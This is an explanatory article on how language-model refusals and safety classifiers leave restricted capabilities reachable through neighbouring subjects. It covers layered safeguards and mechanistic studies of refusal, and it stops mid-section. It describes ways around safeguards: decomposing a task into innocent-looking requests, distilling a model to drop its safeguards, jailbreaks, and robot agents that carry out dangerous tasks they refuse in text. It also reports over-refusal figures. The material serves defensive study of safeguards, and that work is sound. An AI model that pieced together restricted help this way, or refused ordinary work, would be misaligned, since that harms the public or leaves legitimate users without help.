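# Why language models' refusals leave capabilities reachable from neighbouring domains

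## What a refusal covers and what an adjacent domain is

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer. A refusal covers only the request, and the knowledge needed to answer it is usually relevant to other subjects too. Models discuss those subjects freely because medicine, chemistry teaching and software repair depend on them. People who build or judge safeguards therefore need to know how much of the declined material users can still get through permitted subjects.

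### Knowledge first, refusals afterwards

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up facts, methods and skills from every subject the text covers. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves towards users, including when it refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method as teaching a refusal boundary, in which the model either complies in full or declines outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper's alternative, safe-completions, trains on the safety of the answer instead. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a prompt but does not remove the underlying knowledge.

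Two recent releases illustrate this. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it runs on the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no added training data or new tuning. OpenAI changed only the limit on what the model answers and the list of who may use it. On a 60-question test of biological risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% (38) right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% (47) right.

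OpenAI allows for this effect when it estimates what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, also gives a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Astra's result to 90%. The same adjustment gives GPT-Rosalind-6 85%, so Astra's adjusted score probably credits it with a few answers it would have got wrong. OpenAI presents the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, and the comparison suggests that it is one. The unadjusted score understates Astra's ability by much more than any overstatement in the adjusted score.

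The gap is larger in cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a vetted-access setting called Daybreak Blue for people who defend computer systems. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a software flaw can be abused. Under Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. Changing an access setting would not teach a model to write exploits, so Astra must already have been able to write them under the standard safeguards. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and vetted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate, broader set of cyber requests.

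*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, Anthropic may still serve a response from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

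### The layers of a deployed safeguard

Refusal training is rarely the only safeguard. OpenAI's *path to astra*, an account of how the company prepared the release, describes classifiers that back up the trained refusals and a slower process of detection and disruption that backs up the classifiers. The system card gives the details and is a good current example of the safeguards between a user and a refused answer.

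The usage policy comes first. It is a written set of rules about what customers may do with the product, and OpenAI's prohibits malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The policy doesn't block anything by itself, but a developer has to decide what counts as a violation before it can train a refusal or block an answer, so the categories in its policies carry over into all the training, blocking and testing that follow. In its biology tests, for example, OpenAI sorts prompts into severe, dual-use and benign.

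Refusal training puts the rules into the model itself. OpenAI trains Astra on a mixture of real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples, and keeps this training separate from that of the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. On the company's biology evaluation, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe prompts and 0.970 for dual-use ones, up from 0.943 and 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain came with slightly more over-refusal, meaning declining or blocking legitimate requests, and the score for answering benign prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI also trained in a second, stricter boundary that covers a wider band of dual-use questions and can be switched on for accounts that look risky.

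Safety classifiers are separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they score as harmful. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and pauses the output for a check. This layer is deliberately stricter than the model and blocks some dual-use help that refusal training alone would allow. It is also imperfect. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal.

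Account enforcement deals with people. When an account passes a risk threshold in the monitoring systems, OpenAI may review it, move it to a stricter configuration, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Similarly, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

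In addition to these layers, both companies have built programmes for vetted users, such as Daybreak Blue. In its programmes, OpenAI loosens some restrictions for people with a verified need, but continues to monitor use and still blocks the highest-risk categories of help.

The layers cover different amounts of a user's activity. Refusal training acts on the current conversation, and the classifiers scan the messages in it. Account enforcement covers a longer history, but it relies heavily on flags from the monitoring systems, so it has little basis for acting against a user whose questions never raise one.

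### A sauce recipe and its neighbours

Suppose a restaurant runs a cooking assistant. The owner wants it to teach anyone to cook but never to reveal the recipe for the restaurant's signature sauce. The assistant learned the recipe from its training data, and it has also learned to refuse when a customer asks for it. This example is harmless, but the serious cases have the same structure, with one restricted item inside a large subject that everybody has good reason to learn.

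| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A prompt that openly asks for the restricted information or act | "What is the recipe for the house sauce?" |
| Refused capability | Something a model could do or explain but declines to on a direct request | Reciting the recipe, which the assistant knows |
| Adjacent domain | A legitimate subject that shares knowledge or skills with a restricted one | Sauce-making in general |
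| Dual-use | Useful for both legitimate and harmful ends | A lesson on thickening, as useful to a rival restaurant as to a home cook |
| Uplift | The improvement in someone's ability to do a task that a model's help brings | How much closer a rival gets to the sauce with the assistant's help |
| Open-weight model | A model whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain | A cook whom anyone can hire and retrain, away from the owner's rules |

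Uplift is how much better a person does with a model's help than they could have done otherwise. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues on novices and biology tasks, in which uplift means performing better "than with internet-only resources". By that standard, an assistant that repeats what every cookbook contains gives a rival no uplift, however close the lesson comes to the secret. An assistant that looks at the rival's failed attempt and explains what went wrong may give a great deal of uplift, even if each remark sounds ordinary. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the Astra card, where it uses its biological and chemical threat models to assess how much a model adds across the whole path to a weapon.

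The terms "dual-use" and "adjacent domain" are easy to confuse. "Dual-use" describes a piece of help, whatever its subject, while an adjacent domain is a whole subject in which nobody would consider most questions sensitive. Security work is the clearest real example. A defender has to understand unfamiliar code, check whether someone could exploit a flaw, and test a patch, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of this work requires techniques with offensive uses. Defensive knowledge can't be fully separated from offensive knowledge. Daybreak Blue exists because a developer that restricts the techniques closest to an attack also restricts defenders.

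### How leakage differs from a jailbreak

Most public discussion of failed safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as adversarial prompts meant to get around refusal training and draw out harmful assistance. In the kitchen example, a customer finds wording that makes the assistant recite the prohibited recipe. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the safeguard failed.

In adjacent-domain leakage, unlike in a jailbreak, each request is acceptable on its face. A reviewer who saw the requests one at a time would allow them all, and would often be right to, since nearly everyone who asks such things has a harmless purpose, such as learning to cook. The boundary between the two is not perfectly clean, because a person who lies about their purpose to make a restricted question look innocent falls somewhere in between. Developers have reason to guard against both, but they need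 different tests. A jailbreak test checks whether anyone can extract an answer that the policy forbids, whereas an evaluator testing for leakage has to start from answers that the policy allows and work out what a person can do with them.

That difference limits what a good jailbreak result can show. Before Astra's release, four private red-teaming organisations (outside teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses) looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ones in cybersecurity, and the company put mitigations in place for them. These results are useful evidence about behaviour that the policies are meant to block, but they reveal very little about what a patient user could learn from behaviour the policies permit.

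OpenAI recognises in its cybersecurity threat model that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful workflow. In biology, the company worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it believes a person with bad intentions would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and it counts on refusals, blocks and bans to make that tiresome. This argument seems sound for someone who keeps running into the blocks, but it is weaker for someone who asks only permitted questions, because they would meet far fewer of the obstacles it depends on.

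### Three routes out of the kitchen

The sauce recipe can get out by three routes, and they put strain on different parts of the safeguard.

In the simplest case, a single answer in a neighbouring domain reveals restricted material. A student innocently asks for an example of a well-balanced brown sauce, and the assistant gives the proportions of the restricted house sauce without naming it. Because the restricted material is all in one answer, a classifier that checks answers has a chance of catching it, provided that it can identify the recipe without the name.

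Several answers can also be combined. One lesson covers how to thicken a sauce of that type, another when to add the acid, and another which spices survive long cooking. No single lesson contains the recipe, but a customer who takes notes may still be able to write down most of it. If the customer planned the questions this way, the method is called decomposition, which means splitting a task into requests that each look acceptable alone. A safeguard that judges each lesson separately would not flag any of them. Detecting the pattern requires some record of earlier questions, which may have come through different accounts.

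On the last route, another cook trains on the permitted lessons and never hears about the sauce. After enough good teaching, however, this cook may be able to taste the sauce and work out how to make it, having learned the general skill that the recipe draws on. The equivalent for language models is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Developers already treat unauthorised distillation as a threat. Help Net Security's report on the Fable release, for example, describes Anthropic's defences against what the company calls illicit distillation. This should worry safeguard designers because anyone running an open-weight second model can leave out the first developer's classifiers and account checks, and can train away any refusals the model has. The analogy doesn't show how much skill passes through permitted answers, which has to be tested empirically.

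### Why the gap matters more now

A leaky safeguard exposes more when the model behind it is more capable, and developers now consider their best models capable enough for this to matter. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. High in biology and chemistry means that a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat.

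The biological rating is the less certain of the two, and OpenAI calls it precautionary. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. Further laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion.

OpenAI's hypothesis is that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, meaning unwritten know-how and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. One of the four tests therefore requires the model to say how to correct errors introduced into common published laboratory protocols. This is the test on which Astra fell short, scoring 41.4% (45.4% if refusals count as correct) against an expert threshold of 54%. Honest laboratory scientists need the same skill every day. If the hypothesis is right, much of what a biology safeguard has to protect is ordinary competence in the adjacent domain,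 and a developer cannot withhold all of it without giving up the model's usefulness to biologists.

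## How refusal training learns its boundary

A developer can't list every request that a model should decline, so refusal training uses examples. It pairs some requests with refusals and others with answers, and from these the model learns a boundary that it also applies to requests unlike any of the examples. Whether a neighbouring subject falls inside that boundary depends on what the examples covered.

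### From labelled examples to a boundary

The developer first turns its policy into categories of harm. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a paper on reducing mistaken refusals, uses seven, including violent crimes, fake news and attacks on privacy. The developer then collects harmful prompts in each category, pairs them with refusals, and pairs harmless prompts with helpful answers.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the desired response *y* to a prompt *x* more probable, usually by minimizing the error −log *p*(*y* | *x*). This formula has no term for harm, so the model only has to pick up on some feature that separates the prompts paired with refusals from those paired with answers, and several features may do that equally well.

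Suppose the restaurant from the previous section trains its cooking assistant on a thousand requests for the house sauce, all refused, and a thousand questions about bread and soup, all answered. The assistant could learn to refuse any prompt that names the house sauce, any prompt about sauces, or any prompt that asks for a secret. All three rules fit every example, but they lead to different responses when a customer asks how to balance a brown sauce, and the training data doesn't determine which rule is right.

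The wording of the refusals matters too. Many training sets use the same short apology for every harmful prompt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, and safety responses written for each prompt. The model learned the fixed refusal much as it learned the unrelated sentence. A stock apology apparently teaches a model to produce a phrase on cue but little about what was wrong with the request.

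### The data-coverage problem

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) formally describes what happens where training examples are missing. Its example is a model that should refuse to write manipulative political material but still answer factual questions about the same election. Ω is the set of all prompts on the topic, and *H* is the harmful subset. The ideal policy *T*(*x*) is 1 (refuse) for prompts in *H* and 0 (answer) for the rest of Ω. A trained model instead has a refusal probability *B*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which changes more gradually than *T* and so can stay high for harmless prompts just outside *H*.

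Gaps in the training data make the fit worse. Each training prompt needs a verified response, but some harmful prompts never yield a usable refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues call the harmful prompts without a verified refusal the "drop set". When they generated refusals with Qwen3-8B, the small open-weight model they were about to train, a single attempt per prompt left 8,009 harmful prompts, or 19.88% of the pool, in the drop set. A developer who discards these prompts may be discarding the hardest cases. Repeated attempts reduced the number to 79, or 0.20%. The researchers don't claim that any one way of filling the gap produced the best final model, so these figures show how many refusals were missing but not how much their absence affects the trained model.

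The other gap in the training data is a shortage of harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones. After training on political refusals with the repeated attempts included, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that look dangerous but aren't, up from 2%. The team then trained a different version of the model with about 5,000 added harmless prompts, each written to be close to a harmful one. On held-out pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Examples close to the boundary help, although the evidence comes from one topic and mostly from one small model.

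The formal account also shows a limit to what better coverage can do for adjacent domains. The drop set contains only harmful prompts that somebody thought to write. It leaves out harmful prompts that nobody imagined, which more coverage work could in principle find. It also leaves out harmless prompts whose answers happen to carry restricted knowledge, and these lie outside *H* by definition. A model that matched the ideal policy exactly, with *B* = *T* everywhere, would still answer these prompts, including one about how to balance a brown sauce.

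### Mismatched generalization

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave the best-known statement of this idea in 2023, calling it "mismatched generalization". As *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises it, a model learns its general abilities from extensive data and can apply them to new situations, whereas safety training uses much less data and tends to fit the patterns in it too closely. The model can therefore handle some inputs that its safety training does not extend to. Wei and his co-authors distinguished this from "competing objectives", in which the aim of being helpful overrides the aim of being safe.

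Their argument was about jailbreaks, but it also applies to neighbouring subjects, which pretraining covers but the categories in the safety data may not. Later research, including the 2026 paper's own tests, has supported the basic claim. It has also shown that the size of the mismatch depends on how the developer trains the model.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of safety training with a standard method on three open-weight models. The staged version cut harmful responses to prompts unlike the training data by 13.6 percentage points, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at about 1% or below. Scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points on a general knowledge test and, for one model, by 3.2 points on a commonsense test. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from the training procedure, and developers can reduce it without simply making models refuse more.

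Other apparent successes are harder to interpret. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on political refusals, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the same model refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so much of the improvement may come from refusing anything that sounds alarming rather than from generalising well from a single topic. Such a crude rule would offer little protection against adjacent-domain leakage, because questions in an adjacent domain rarely sound alarming.

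### A model trained on five risk areas

Narrow training can also have the opposite effect. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, to refuse in a way that supports people in distress instead of just turning them away. They assembled 8,019 prompts with supportive refusals in five areas (suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence) and trained the model on most of them. On 500 held-out prompts from those areas, the refusal rate rose from 90.6% to 100%.

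The team then tried the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are phrased like the benchmark's safe ones. The original model refused 59.0% of them and the trained model only 17.0%, so the training had removed protection the original model had. A general reluctance to refuse doesn't fully explain the drop, because the trained model scored perfectly in the five areas it was trained on. Barmina and colleagues attribute the drop to weak generalisation beyond those areas, and suggest that the model treats the unfamiliar prompts as out of scope.

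The trained model's result on SORRY-Bench doesn't fit that explanation. This benchmark of openly unsafe instructions covers 44 categories, many more than the training data, so if subject were all that mattered, the trained model should have done badly here too. After the team removed prompts that also appeared in its training set, the original model complied with 17.1% of the rest and the trained model with none. SORRY-Bench and the training set both draw on public safety datasets, so their prompts may be similar in style even where the subjects differ. If so, the model may have learned what a typical safety-test prompt looks like at least as much as it learned five subjects. Different judge models scored the two benchmarks, which may also explain some of the difference in results.

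The trained model also had trouble in the areas its training covered. The team had written only 14 example responses and reused them across thousands of prompts. After training, the model often gave a generic crisis message, sometimes in reply to a factual or harmless question, and its average relevance score fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5.

Together with the political experiment, this result makes the side effects of narrow training hard to predict. Training on one topic made one model refuse almost everything that looked dangerous, while training on five areas made another refuse fewer unfamiliar unsafe prompts than before. The models, amounts of data and response styles all differed, so nobody can tell from these two papers which factor determines whether refusals increase or decrease. A developer who adds refusals for one subject has to retest other subjects with both harmful and harmless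 prompts.

### The same request in a new setting

Refusals can also fail to carry over when the subject stays the same but the setting changes. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot. One involved stabbing a doll. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting a pressurised can on a burner. The researchers changed only the means of control, from text, to writing code for the robot, to moving its arms directly.

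The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, and 84% when a text prompt told them they were controlling a robot. In simulation, refusals fell to 25% when the models wrote code and to 19% when they directed the arms from camera images. Six of the models also directed a physical robot from camera images, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its physical trials.

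Missing object names don't fully explain why the models complied. When Sun and colleagues gave the models in simulation the same list of objects that the text versions had received, refusals stayed at 18%. This doesn't show that the models considered what the objects would do. In the 174 physical runs where a model complied with the burner task, none mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models raised these hazards in text. The researchers read the transcripts and found several causes: models misidentified objects, which was the most common cause, were unsure what the objects were, failed to think through the consequences, or understood the act and went ahead anyway. Only the last of these is plainly a failure of safety training.

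Each task had a single wording, and each condition had few trials. Some results also went in the opposite direction. Two Claude models answered every user's text request about the doll, yet the robot agents refused that task more often than most others. Still, the overall drop in refusals is large and appears for every model. It shows how closely refusals can depend on the form of a request. It is weaker evidence about adjacent domains, because the dangerous act was the same in both settings and a correct refusal policy would have covered it in both.

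### What refusal looks like inside the network

A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average activity on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses gives a direction in the space of possible activity. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single such direction largely controls refusal in open-weight chat models. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Most later work on the subject started from this finding.

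It left open what the direction represents. Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether both kinds of refusal use the same machinery. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. One set might include requests for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and that of a real private individual, which it shouldn't give. Each has a nearly identical partner that the model can properly answer, such as a request for a library's number. Subtracting the partner removes most of the effect of topic and wording.

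Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is an angle of roughly 37 to 46 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart. A simple detector trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Signals specific to each kind of refusal became pronounced mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues use the term "commit-then-specify" for this pattern, in which the model first commits to declining and later layers supply the reason.

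A large part of refusal is therefore a general tendency to decline that isn't closely tied to the subject. The results don't show what happens near the boundary, though, because the researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. This excluded the ambiguous prompts that matter most for adjacent domains.

### Whether recognising harm and refusing can come apart

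If refusal is a general tendency to decline, a model might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this in three open-weight models. At the end of the user's instruction, the models' internal activity clustered mainly by whether the prompt was harmful. Just before the reply, it clustered mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Even when a model wrongly answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, its activity at the earlier point still reflected whether the prompt was harmful.

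To test whether the separation affected behaviour, the researchers gave the model harmless instructions and asked after each one whether it could cause harm. Pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction made the model more likely to refuse, but its answer still tended to be no.

Later papers support the separation in other ways:

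- *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code-writing models after harmful training had broken their refusals. They complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful test requests. A detector reading their late layers could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, with a score above 0.97 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
- *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detects harm in much the same way across languages but refuses unevenly. The change in activity that accompanies a refusal was almost unrelated to the harm direction at every layer.
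- Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, disabled a tiny fraction of parameters and greatly reduced harmful answers. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Further training largely restored the harmful answers, a sign that the underlying knowledge had survived.

Recognition and refusal are thus separable, at least in the small and mid-sized open-weight models that researchers can inspect. It is less certain how much of a model's understanding feeds into a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived later training, while its refusal mechanism mostly formed in that later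 training. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and drew little on the broader moral content. However, the main experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and a similar check on a Llama model suggested that its refusals drew on moral content more widely.

Because recognising harm and refusing are separate, a model with a low refusal rate may be failing to recognise harm, or recognising it without refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't distinguish these two cases. Better safety data would help in the first case, and a stronger link between recognition and refusal would help in the second. *HARC* (2026) proposes a defence that couples the harm-recognition and refusal directions.

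That defence is limited in adjacent domains because it needs a signal of harm to connect to the refusal, and an ordinary question about sauces probably produces none. Removing the knowledge isn't an easy alternative. Orgad and colleagues' method separated harmful answering from a model's other abilities, but in a control experiment it couldn't separate factual knowledge in the same way.

### Rewarding the answer instead of classifying the request

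OpenAI's safe-completions, introduced in August 2025 and used in GPT-5, are the main attempt to move away from a refusal boundary based on the request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts that ask for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other suspiciously. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse in the traditional way, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the suspicious one outright. The information was equally risky both times, but o3 had learned to react to the apparent intent.

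Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal that offers an alternative. The model then practises on safety-related prompts and receives a reward for each response, calculated as

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Because the two are multiplied, a serious violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative. With invented scores, a request for the house sauce might work out like this:

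| The assistant's answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general lesson plus some of the secret proportions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A general lesson on sauces of that type | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model still refuses users who state a clear intention to cause harm.

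Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture and recipe apart from the safety training, so a difference between them should come from the method. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. An automatic grader scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

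| | Controlled pair: refusal training → safe-completions | Production pair: o3 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts (automatic) | Improved | Up 9 percentage points |
| Safety on malicious prompts (automatic) | About the same | Up 10 percentage points |
| Share of responses rated safe (human) | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| More helpful in direct comparison (human) | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |
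| Clearly unsafe responses (human) | Down 33% | Down 50% |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than the production pair, whose larger safety gains may be due in large part to GPT-5 being a stronger model. The controlled pair's safety gains are modest. The clearest benefit is on dual-use prompts, where refusal training has the most trouble. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, though the paper argues that the extra failures were probably less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

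GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less severe than o3's. Among unsafe responses to the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of the helpfulness gains are less impressive than they look. The controlled model gained more than a point on malicious prompts, but the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest possible score, so adding some safety advice to a refusal raises its score almost automatically. The human comparisons are more convincing here because reviewers chose the response they found more useful.

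### Answers that are harmful only together

Grading the answer helps when a single reply would reveal the whole recipe. Training on the grader's scores rewards the model for leaving out the secret proportions, even when the question was innocent.

The method is much weaker when the harm lies in a combination of responses, because the reward depends on one prompt and one final response. Each of the three cooking lessons from the previous section is compliant, so each has *s* = 1 and earns a reward equal to its full helpfulness, even though together they give most of the sauce recipe. Yuan and colleagues graded each response separately in their tests and didn't examine combinations.

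Safe-completions could make it either harder or easier for a user to piece together restricted information from several answers. They leave operational detail out of restricted answers, so each answer should be less useful to someone assembling a recipe. But they also replace some flat refusals with general explanations, so a patient user can collect more pieces. Which effect is larger probably depends on the subject. Leaving out detail protects well when the detail is the hard part, but when the hard part is understanding how the steps fit together, a set of clear general explanations may supply most of what the user lacked.

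A grader could in principle also read the earlier answers and judge how much the latest one adds to them. That would require examples of harmful combinations to train on, and the coverage problem would return on a larger scale because there are far more possible sequences of questions than single questions. It would also produce a new kind of over-refusal, in which the assistant might refuse to give a home cook a fourth lesson after the first three but answer the same question from a newcomer.

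## How classifiers decide what to block, and what wider blocking costs

Refusal training and safe-completions both change the model that writes the answer. A safety classifier doesn't need to be helpful, so a developer can make it much stricter than that model and adjust its strictness without retraining anything. It is hard to choose a setting that stops misuse without also blocking much ordinary chemistry and biology.

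### From a written policy to a block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a system. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. The version for chemical weapons, for example, blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes example prompts and answers for each category, and the team creates more by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise changing the form of these examples. Because the examples come from written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real misuse to learn from.

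The team trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ are the tokens so far, the score is

*p*ₖ = *P*(the full answer is harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

and the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₖ rises above a threshold θ. A single high score is enough, however low the others are, so the system blocks an answer whenever the largest *p*ₖ exceeds θ.

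Suppose the restaurant's cooking assistant is explaining brown sauces. The score might be 0.05 after the opening sentence, 0.40 when the assistant turns to proportions, and 0.85 once those proportions resemble the house sauce (these numbers are invented). A threshold of 0.8 would stop the explanation at that point, while a threshold of 0.9 would let it finish. The choice between them depends on how much risk the owner will tolerate.

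Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within fixed limits on over-refusal. Over-refusal could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Neither collection consists mainly of scientific work, so a system can meet both limits and still block a large share of scientists' questions.

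### Judging the subject or judging what an answer enables

A classifier can learn to detect either a subject, such as biology, or answers that would help someone do something restricted. The two approaches treat neighbouring subjects very differently, as the kitchen example shows.

| What the customer asks for | Rule against sauces | Rule against giving away the house sauce |
|---|---|---|
| The house recipe | Blocks | Blocks |
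| How to thicken a brown sauce | Blocks | Allows |
| A typical brown sauce, which happens to match the house recipe | Blocks | Blocks, if the classifier recognises the proportions |
| Which spices survive long cooking in a stew | Allows | Allows |

The rule against sauces is simple to apply, but it blocks every home cook who wants to make gravy. It also covers only questions about sauces, so the stew question gets through even though the answer is just as useful for making the sauce. The rule about the house recipe blocks fewer home cooks, but it needs a classifier good enough at cooking to recognise the recipe when it isn't named. It also lets the stew question through, because that answer reveals very little of the recipe by itself.

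Deployed systems mix the two approaches. OpenAI's fast first tier detects topics, and its slower second tier classifies the kind of threat the answer poses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly. A topic filter saves money, but the second tier only checks what the filter flags, so it may never examine restricted knowledge that comes up in a conversation about another subject.

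A classifier needs many examples of harmless content to learn to judge what an answer enables. When Sharma and colleagues added examples generated from the list of allowed categories, the classifiers became more than 40% better at catching attacks. The harmless examples probably helped because the team sets thresholds to limit over-refusal. A classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within those limits, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

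Classifiers built from a model that had been through harmlessness training did worse than classifiers built from one that had only been pretrained. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earlier training leaves behind broad ideas of harm, such as that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, which get in the way of a narrower definition.

Current products differ widely in how well they draw this distinction. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests whether models' refusals separate harmless compounds from controlled ones. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, refused almost every controlled compound but also about 95% of the harmless ones, so its refusals hardly indicated whether a compound was dangerous. GPT-5.5 separated harmless compounds from well-known controlled ones particularly well, but did poorly on unfamiliar variants. Changing how a prompt identified a compound also changed refusal rates, by about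 15 percentage points on average for one group. The benchmark tests whole systems, so it can't distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to rely more on recognizing familiar names and structures than on assessing what a compound could do.

### A shortcut in guard models

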